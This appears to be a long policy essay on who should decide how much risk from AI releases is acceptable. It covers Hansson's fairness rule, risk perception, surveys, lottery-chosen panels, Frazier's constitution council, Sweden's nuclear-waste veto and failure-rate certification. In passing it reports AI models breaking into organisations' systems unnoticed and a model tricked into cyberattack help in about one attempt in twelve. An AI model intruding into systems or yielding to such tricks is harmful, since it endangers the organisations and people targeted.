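| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | Almost all technology has to stop, including cars |
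| it meets the previous rule, or several people share the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | People may drive, but can't trade different kinds of risk |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Two towns may each live with a factory that serves the other, but one class may do nearly all the dangerous work for very little |
| it belongs to such a system and the system is equitable | She must also receive a fair share of the advantages |

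Hansson proposes the last rule as a preliminary one. Under it, nobody can veto other people's driving. Each person accepts some danger from others and may impose similar danger on them, and everyone is better off than if nobody could drive. The rule still protects the individual, because a benefit to strangers can't by itself justify exposing her to danger.

Even if 500 million people enjoy its chatbot, a developer would have to explain under this rule how a pensioner who never uses it benefits from a system in which such products are available. She might get better medical care, or banks might use similar models to stop more fraud than chatbots cause. If she gets no benefit, the developer or the government would have to reduce her risk or give her a share of the gains.

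Hansson says his rule needs further specification, and Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only sketches. For example, "to her advantage" could mean better than life without chatbots or better than life outside society altogether, and almost any product would pass the second test. The rule is also hard to apply to a catastrophe. A disaster that killed everyone would distribute its harm equally, but nobody would be left to receive the advantages meant to compensate for it.

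Hansson's rule also doesn't specify who decides whether a system is equitable. An expert could apply it on everyone's behalf without speaking to them. The developer is a poor choice because it would be judging whether its own product treats other people fairly. But the rule alone gives no reason to prefer a regulator, a court or a vote over the other two.

### What exposed people know

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, gives a more practical reason for involving the public. It recommends that affected people take part from the beginning, when analysts are still deciding what to study, because even an excellent technical analysis is of little use if it addresses the wrong problem. The committee wanted analysis and discussion to alternate, so that people could use each to correct the other.

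In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and government, argued that predictive methods such as risk assessment tend to omit whatever falls outside their assumptions. She wanted decision-makers to consider more carefully how experts frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what people can learn from past failures. Analysts often treat vulnerable groups as sets of statistics, which may leave out things that members of those groups know about their own situation.

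The sociologist Brian Wynne described an example from Cumbria, in northern England, where rain carried radioactive caesium onto hill sheep farms after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The government expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last about three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. Its scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay, but the hills had acid, peaty soil, where grass kept absorbing it. The scientists also penned sheep on treated plots to test a remedy. The farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

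Munthe argues that it is rational for people to protest against having a dangerous installation near their homes. He thinks these protests can improve decisions, so officials should take them seriously.

But people exposed to a risk do not always know about it. The Cumbrian farmers knew their sheep, but they needed scientists to measure the caesium. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems, at least two of the victims did not notice. Hansson describes a substance that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. It makes five more people ill, but neither they nor a statistician could distinguish the increase from chance.

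People can also pass on this kind of knowledge. A hospital can tell a developer which of its computers it can't repair quickly, and the developer can use that information without giving the hospital a vote. So the argument from knowledge supports a right to be heard early enough to affect the tests, but not a right to decide.

### Vivid dangers

The most serious objection to letting the public set limits is that people often fear the wrong things. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is.

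He drew on experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001). Their participants would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is fairly sensible. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, less than one and a half times as much for a shock that was 99 times more likely.

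Misjudging risk can kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. Similarly, a public frightened by a film about killer robots might demand strict limits to guard against a remote danger and ignore a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

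Governments can make the same mistakes when they respond to the public. In *Risk within Reason* (1990), the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argued that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but conspicuous dangers, and to hard-to-estimate dangers from new technologies, while doing too little about risks such as driving and diet.

Some apparent mistakes about risk turn out to be differences in values. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The League's members estimated that nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, but they ranked it first because they were thinking about a possible disaster. The Dutch regulator's nuclear limit reflects a similar aversion to large disasters,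 so the aversion need not be irrational. But the League's members also expected far larger disasters than the experts did, so the disagreement was partly about facts.

Sunstein wants governments to respond to people's values without adopting their factual errors. One way is to let specialists estimate the risk while the public helps choose the limit. This only partly solves the problem, because the participants in the shock experiment knew the probabilities and still gave them little weight. People may therefore set too strict a limit on a frightening harm even when they have a perfect estimate of the risk. Comparing several dangers at once might reduce this error, since people may reconsider if they see that their limit for one kind of death is a thousand times stricter than for another.

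### The people whom a refusal would hurt

Giving power to the people at risk will not always make a limit stricter, because a limit that is too strict can also harm them. In October 1988, more than a thousand people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental AIDS drugs. Many of them had the disease and would have borne the risk of the drugs themselves, and they thought the regulator was too cautious.

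Zeckhauser and Viscusi warn that extravagance is likely when the people who bear a risk don't share the cost of reducing it. If potential victims of the imaginary chatbot decided alone and paid none of the cost, they would want the developer to install even the second filter, which costs more than the harm it prevents. A developer that decided alone and paid for none of the harm would reject even the first filter, which is well worth its cost.

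The affected public has to include people who would benefit from a product, since a patient who loses access to a useful diagnosis also bears a risk. If only the likely victims of fraud set the limit on a chatbot, they would impose a risk on those patients without giving them a say, which is what they accuse the developer of doing.

### "Safe enough" in AI

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) apply some of these arguments to AI. They write that the dangers are "risks to all of us" and that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They want government, academia and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable.

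At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set such thresholds "with input from trusted actors". Under that wording, a company can choose whom it trusts. Newman and colleagues want outsiders to help set the thresholds as well as check whether a model has crossed them. They point out that governments do not let food and drug companies be the sole judges of their own products.

This comparison is a good argument against leaving the decision to developers, but it rests on their conflict of interest and would apply equally if nobody outside the company faced any danger. The appeal to "all of us" gives a reason to include the people at risk, but professors and campaign groups are not necessarily those people. A university researcher may understand biological weapons very well and know nothing about how fraudsters approach a pensioner. Civil society groups may represent the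 pensioner better, but she elected neither them nor the researcher.

Wider participation could also change which harms count. In a separate paper, Newman and her colleagues recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Several, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, are already common in companies' frameworks. Two others, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, are mostly left out of OpenAI's framework. Someone who has lost a job or been denied a loan because of an AI system might draw up a different list.

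### Veto, vote, hearing or reasons

Individuals should have a veto only when their refusal leaves other people free to go ahead. A patient can refuse to let an AI system read her scan without stopping other patients from using it. But if a model might shut down her hospital, she can't opt out of that risk on her own, and if her refusal stopped the release, everyone else who wanted the model would have to go without it.

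For risks that people can't escape individually, the argument from values supports letting people vote on the limit, directly or through elected representatives. Everyone should have a vote, because everyone either faces the risk or might lose the benefit. But a vote doesn't protect a minority. In the example with 40 million users and 10 million non-users, the users could outvote the non-users every time and leave them $600 million worse off each year. A system that met Hansson's requirement of fairness would have to restrict what the majority could decide.

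Groups that face an unusual danger also have a claim to be heard before anyone sets the limit or designs the tests. This matters most when they know something the developer doesn't, as the Cumbrian farmers did. Their evidence may deserve great weight, but others can still check it.

The right to reasons covers the most people, because anyone exposed to the danger has it, regardless of citizenship or special knowledge. A developer in California owes an explanation even to a person in Kenya whom it endangers. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm would not be enough. That person would need to know what risk remained, what they got in return, and why the exchange was fair. This right is weak on its own, because a developer can give bad reasons and release the product anyway, but it becomes much stronger if someone other than the developer can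 reject those reasons.

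## How affected people could take part in the decision

People at risk can take part in a decision in several ways, from answering a poll to refusing to host a project. The table lists these methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Who takes part | What they receive | What they produce | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | A sample of the public | A question | Percentages | Nobody |
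| Consultation | Whoever replies, or people the organiser recruits | A proposal or a list of issues | Comments or a ranking | The organiser may have to reply |
| Panel chosen by lot | Typically about 100 people | Days or weeks of evidence and discussion | Recommendations | Nobody, unless a government has promised to |
| Seats on a deciding body | A few outsiders | The same papers as the other members | Votes | The organisation, if they win the vote |
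| Local veto | A community, usually through its council | Years of studies and money for its own experts | Yes or no | Everyone |

The weaker methods are quick and can reach a whole country, while the stronger ones can take decades and work best when it is clear who is affected.

### What opinion surveys leave out

When Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between two policies, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Asked who should test AI for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies.

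Many people trust neither the government nor companies to decide. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a British survey published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

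In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of 2,000 American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. These answers are evidence against leaving the decision to developers alone, but they don't include a limit on acceptable risk. One respondent may have taken "proven safe" to mean no risk at all, and another may have taken it to mean about as safe as flying. Similarly, the exit poll of November 2026 shows that many voters care about AI, but not how much risk they would accept.

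A survey question about a limit would be hard to answer quickly. Suppose a medical chatbot would prevent 400 deaths a year and cause 40, and another year of testing would reduce the 40 to 20. Waiting would lead to 360 more deaths that year and 20 fewer each year after, so it would take 18 years to make up the loss. Someone with ten seconds to answer would probably choose more testing. Given an afternoon, they might change their mind, or might decide that a death the chatbot causes is worse than one it fails to prevent.

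### OpenAI as a "committed audience"

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public influence over technology, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the census on sex, age, income and region. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise. Participants saw two statements at a time about making AI safe for the public and chose the more important one. They could also add their own statements.

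The final list had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements, so the organisers had not anticipated what mattered most to them. The top statement was about relying too much on a technology people don't understand, and the second was about the need for enough regulation. The lowest-ranked was a proposal to drop the rules and let AI "run wild". On average, statements about oversight and governance ranked above those about any particular danger.

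The method had two weaknesses as a guide to acceptable risk. Participants ranked their concerns without learning what trade-offs addressing each one would involve, so a high rank doesn't show how much they would give up to address it. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, so participants could ask OpenAI to be careful but not to stop.

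OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would consider the results and respond. Its staff met six of the participants. In a reply printed with the report, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work it was already doing. It did not promise to change how it made release decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance, a related problem, to its standard safety tests. By then it also faced the Raine family's lawsuit, so it is hard to attribute the change to the consultation.

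A company that consults the public can choose the question, the timing and how much weight to give the answer. Facebook used to let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of users took part. In 2012 fewer than 1% did. Most of them voted against the changes, but Facebook adopted the changes anyway and abolished the votes. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, cites these votes as a failed experiment and warns of "participation washing", in which consultation becomes a token exercise.

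Consultations by American federal agencies have more force. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and explain its final decision, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection. A developer could similarly promise to publish its proposed risk limit, let an outside body collect comments, and answer the main ones before a release. The developer could still reject every comment, but it would have to give reasons for rejecting the main ones.

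### Panels chosen by lot

A panel chosen by lot gives ordinary people time to study a question, hear from experts on different sides and argue with one another. Fortune (2023) names the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion and the French convention on the climate as the best-known examples. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members, who met over five weekends. Its recommendations went to parliament and led to a 2018 referendum in which two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The French climate convention had 150 members. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without a filter", then rejected some and weakened others. Both panels could only advise, so their influence depended on politicians.

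People used to thinking about abortion might still struggle to follow a debate on AI. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, support lay panels but concede that in the most specialised fields a panel will follow the most persuasive expert. This is a good reason not to ask a panel to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. It is a weaker reason not to ask what likelihood would be too high, although experts could still sway the answer through the comparisons they choose. Letting developers, their critics and likely victims each choose some of the witnesses would be one protection against this.

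Discussion can also make a conflict of interest look like a misunderstanding. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* is sceptical that people can reason their way to the best view of the public good. A chatbot's users and the pensioners whom fraudsters use it to rob may understand each other perfectly and still want different limits on it. A panel should therefore report how many members disagreed and why, as well as what most members could accept.

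A panel also can't meet before every release. OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical abilities and released it 27 days later, which is less time than most panels need to hear their witnesses. But a panel could set limits for a few kinds of harm in advance and revise them every two years, while regulators or evaluators apply them to each model. Nobody could foresee every danger, so the law would also need a default for harms that no limit covered. Waiting for the panel by default would delay useful products, but allowing release by default would let developers decide the newest and least understood cases.

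Members of the public have already helped decide how a language model should behave, though not how much risk to accept. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on principles collected from the public with one trained on a developer's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic, which took part in the research, later chose one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to add to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

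### Kevin Frazier's constitution council

In June 2026 Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposed a council of 100 Americans whose choices would have consequences. Members would be chosen at random to represent the country and would serve for two years. They would select "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out the values and rules they train a model to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are examples.

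Council members would first spend three months learning about AI from material compiled by experts in government and industry. They would then choose three constitutions from those submitted by others. AI developers, research organisations and universities could submit candidates, as could any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would analyse the candidates and test how models trained on each one behaved, but would not choose among them. The three constitutions would stay in force for two years unless CAISI recalled the council because models had changed. The next council could keep, amend or replace them.

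Developers would not have to use the chosen constitutions, but the federal government would buy only models that followed one of them. Frazier expects that few companies would give up federal contracts and that other large customers would come to prefer the same standard. He also thinks people would trust the council more than they would trust Congress, whose decision a large share of the public would reject automatically.

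The plan sensibly asks lay members to choose between values and leaves the testing to specialists. But the council can only choose among the options it is given, so the result depends heavily on who writes them, and a developer with a legal department can draft a constitution more easily than a pensioners' club can collect 100,000 signatures. A random draw may also miss small groups. If 1% of the population had lost money to AI fraud, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 members had, and balancing the council by age, sex and region would not necessarily fix that.

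The government would probably find it harder to impose a constitution on every developer than on those it buys from. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of these documents conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A condition on the government's own purchases is probably easier to defend, because a developer can decline the contract. But it protects fewer people, because a company could train one model for federal agencies and sell a different one to everybody else.

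Frazier's council would govern how a model behaves more than whether a developer may release it. For example, all three constitutions might require a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse such help, but about one in twelve attempts to trick it still succeeded. The council would have no say on whether that rate was low enough for release.

Frazier and Reddie's later plan would use panels of people chosen by lot to judge sealed hypothetical cases, such as a difficult legal dispute. Models would be scored on how closely their answers and reasoning matched the panel's, and officials would use the scores when choosing which model to buy. They admit that a model would lose points for reasoning better than the public, and that developers might train their models to agree with the public. This plan also concerns the government's choice of models, so a private company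 could still release a model that scored badly.

### Seats where the decision is made

A representative with a seat on the deciding body can see the evidence for a particular product and vote on whether it is safe enough. American universities and hospitals already use review boards in this way to decide whether federally funded research on people is too dangerous. Each board must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. If the board rejects a study, the institution's leaders can't overrule it.

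A similar board at an AI developer could review dangerous tests as well as releases. It might have asked what would happen to people outside the company if the agents in OpenAI's hacking test reached the internet. But a research board's members are appointed by the institution it oversees, and on a board of five, the other four can outvote a single outsider. An AI board would need an outside body to choose its public members, and perhaps a rule that the riskiest tests require the consent of at least one of them.

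A representative of affected people who has a seat on the board can promise confidentiality and then read about weaknesses that the developer can't publish. But she can't fully explain her vote to the people she represents, so they can't easily tell whether she has understood the evidence or just grown friendly with the staff. The board could publish each member's vote immediately and the technical reasons after the developer has fixed the weakness.

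Lay members can also learn a great deal. After the protests of 1988, AIDS activists won seats on committees that planned federal drug trials, and some learned the science well enough to change how researchers designed the trials. Many of the activists had the disease, which gave them a strong reason to learn, but a person whose risk from AI is small and uncertain may not want to spend years on a committee.

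### Sweden's veto over nuclear waste

In Sweden, the people at risk from a dangerous project have held real power over it. The country's nuclear companies must dispose of their spent fuel, and SKB, which they jointly own, plans to seal it in copper canisters surrounded by clay, about 500 metres down in the bedrock. The waste will remain dangerous for up to 100,000 years.

Around 1980 the Swedish nuclear industry started test drilling for a waste site without telling local people why, because it regarded the work as pure research. At Kynnefjäll in western Sweden, protesters guarded the site day and night for almost twenty years, and no drilling took place there. At two other sites SKB called in the police to remove protesters. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* describes how this opposition forced SKB to stop treating the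 choice of site as a purely technical matter.

In 1992 SKB wrote to all 286 Swedish municipalities asking whether any would allow a preliminary study. Only Storuman and Malå, both in the far north, let it carry one out. In Storuman, 71% of voters rejected going further in 1995, and in Malå 54% did in 1997. SKB complained that 55% of Storuman's voters had made up their minds as soon as they heard of the plan, which it took as a sign of emotion. But SKB had also formed a view before its studies, believing that almost any municipality would be suitable. Residents asked why the north should take waste from reactors in the south, a question about fairness that SKB's studies never addressed.

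SKB next turned to municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. Östhammar, home of the Forsmark power station, agreed to a study within four weeks. Oskarshamn took 17 months and used its position to demand clear criteria for the final choice and the right to withdraw. It had already obtained up to 2 million kronor a year for its own experts and public information, from a fund that the nuclear industry pays for. The government extended this funding to other municipalities in the search. In Östhammar, some of the money went to a local group that criticised the project.

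Under Swedish law, the government can permit a nuclear waste site only if the municipal council approves. An exception nicknamed the "veto valve" lets the government overrule a refusal in the national interest, but not if another municipality might be willing or a better site might exist. SKB had spent years saying that suitable rock lay all over Sweden, so it could hardly claim that only one site was possible. In 1997 the environment minister also assured the municipalities that overruling them would not be an acceptable solution.

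SKB chose Forsmark in 2009 and applied for permission in 2011. In January 2018 the radiation regulator recommended approval, but the Land and Environment Court wanted more evidence that the copper would resist corrosion (Supreme Administrative Court of Sweden, 2023). On 13 October 2020 Östhammar's council voted yes by 38 to 7, with three abstentions (Östhammar Municipality, *Östhammars kommun säger ja till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle i Forsmark*). *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility* reports that 82% of respondents had supported the plan in a local poll that year. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and a court allowed construction to begin in October 2024.

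The municipality separated the risk estimate from the decision to accept the risk. Some councillors wanted to wait for the regulator to review new results from copper tested for twenty years. The deputy mayor, Margareta Widén Berggren, answered that the council relied on the regulator as the expert authority. MKG, an office run by environmental groups, called this a mistake in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020), because the results showed extensive corrosion and might have changed the regulator's opinion. If the estimate had changed after the vote, the town would have accepted a different risk from the one it had considered. A community with a veto should therefore be able to reconsider when the estimate changes substantially.

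MKG also points out that the area depends on nuclear jobs, that SKB supports local sport and culture, and that the municipality had negotiated compensation. These facts make the consent less free than it looks, though not worthless. Compensation also shares the benefits with the people who bear the risk, and Storuman and Malå had shown that a poor region could refuse.

### Why a veto is harder for AI

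A nuclear waste repository has a fixed location, and in Östhammar an elected council can speak for the municipality's roughly 22,000 residents. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable group, because the people who might lose their savings to a fraudster using it live everywhere and nobody knows in advance who they are.

When Malå refused the waste, SKB could look elsewhere, so one town's veto did not decide for the whole country. If a town could stop anyone from releasing an AI model, it would be deciding for everyone, and if it could only ban the model within its borders, it would still be exposed to attacks from outside. Östhammar's residents also got jobs and compensation in return for the risk, which would be hard to arrange for victims whom nobody can identify. And the municipality took part in the process for more than 25 years while the repository's basic design changed little,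 whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

A local veto would work better for AI products used in a definite place. A city could refuse robotaxis, or a school district could refuse a tutoring system, without stopping anyone else from using them. Towns could also veto data centres, although this would give them a say over noise, water and electricity, not the models running inside.

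Even the Swedish process did not give every exposed person a vote. The authorities offered the Finnish islands of Åland, across the water from Östhammar, representation in the regional talks but no veto. The Espoo Convention of 1991, a treaty among European countries, requires a government to consult neighbours whom a project might seriously harm. An AI product could harm people in almost any country. A developer's home government could let people abroad submit objections and require an answer, or a panel could reserve places for them.

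In 2021, organisers chose 100 people by lottery from around the world for a citizens' assembly alongside the United Nations climate conference, although the conference did not have to follow its advice. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may now be better placed than governments to run a global deliberation. It concedes that an unrepresentative process would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. Those generations first had to win power over the institutions, however, and a company running a deliberation could stop inviting people before they gained any such power.

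### A failure rate for engineers to certify

However people agree on a limit, engineers have to be able to test a product against it. Levy and Perl would have an authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions before any testing. They say engineers or the developer must not make this choice, and call for "structured public deliberation" on it. But they don't specify how this deliberation would work, and compare it to the expert discussions that produced aviation's limit. A panel chosen by lot could recommend a failure rate, and the authority could adopt it or explain why not.

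Their example is an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The test has four steps:

1. Engineers take many images that the system already classifies correctly.
2. They alter each image at random within the agreed range, for instance by adding glare.
3. They record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer each time, and use the pattern of these scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
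4. They average the results over all the images and add a margin for chance. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The test does not require access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator could repeat it. The developer would have to repeat the test after any important update, but the public would not have to choose δ again.

The authority can also divide δ between causes of failure, weighting each by how often it occurs. The table uses invented figures and a limit of 10 failures per million encounters with a pedestrian.

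| Cause of failure | Share of encounters | Failures allowed per million affected encounters | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Glare | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 300 | 3 |

The way engineers divide δ can expose some people to much more risk than others. Someone who always walks to work facing the rising sun, for example, would meet cars with a failure rate of 37 per million, more than three times the average. The people who set δ should therefore see how engineers propose to divide it.

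Panel members should also know what a test can prove. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours for their braking example and use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin for chance. For 99% confidence, the test needs about 2.3 divided by the square of the margin in images. A margin of 1 in 1,000 needs about 2.3 million images. A margin of one in a billion needs about 2.3 billion billion, which would take 73 years at a billion images a second, even if the system never failed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative, and other methods need far fewer tests. But a panel that chose one in a billion because it sounded safe might set a limit that nobody could check.

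The method suits chatbots less well. It assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment, but they often don't when the alterations are typing errors. In one experiment the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. An error of that size would be small enough for a limit of one failure in 20, but it is 1,700 times as large as a limit of one in a million. The test also leaves out deliberate attacks, so a fraudster who found the right wording could still manipulate a chatbot that had passed it.
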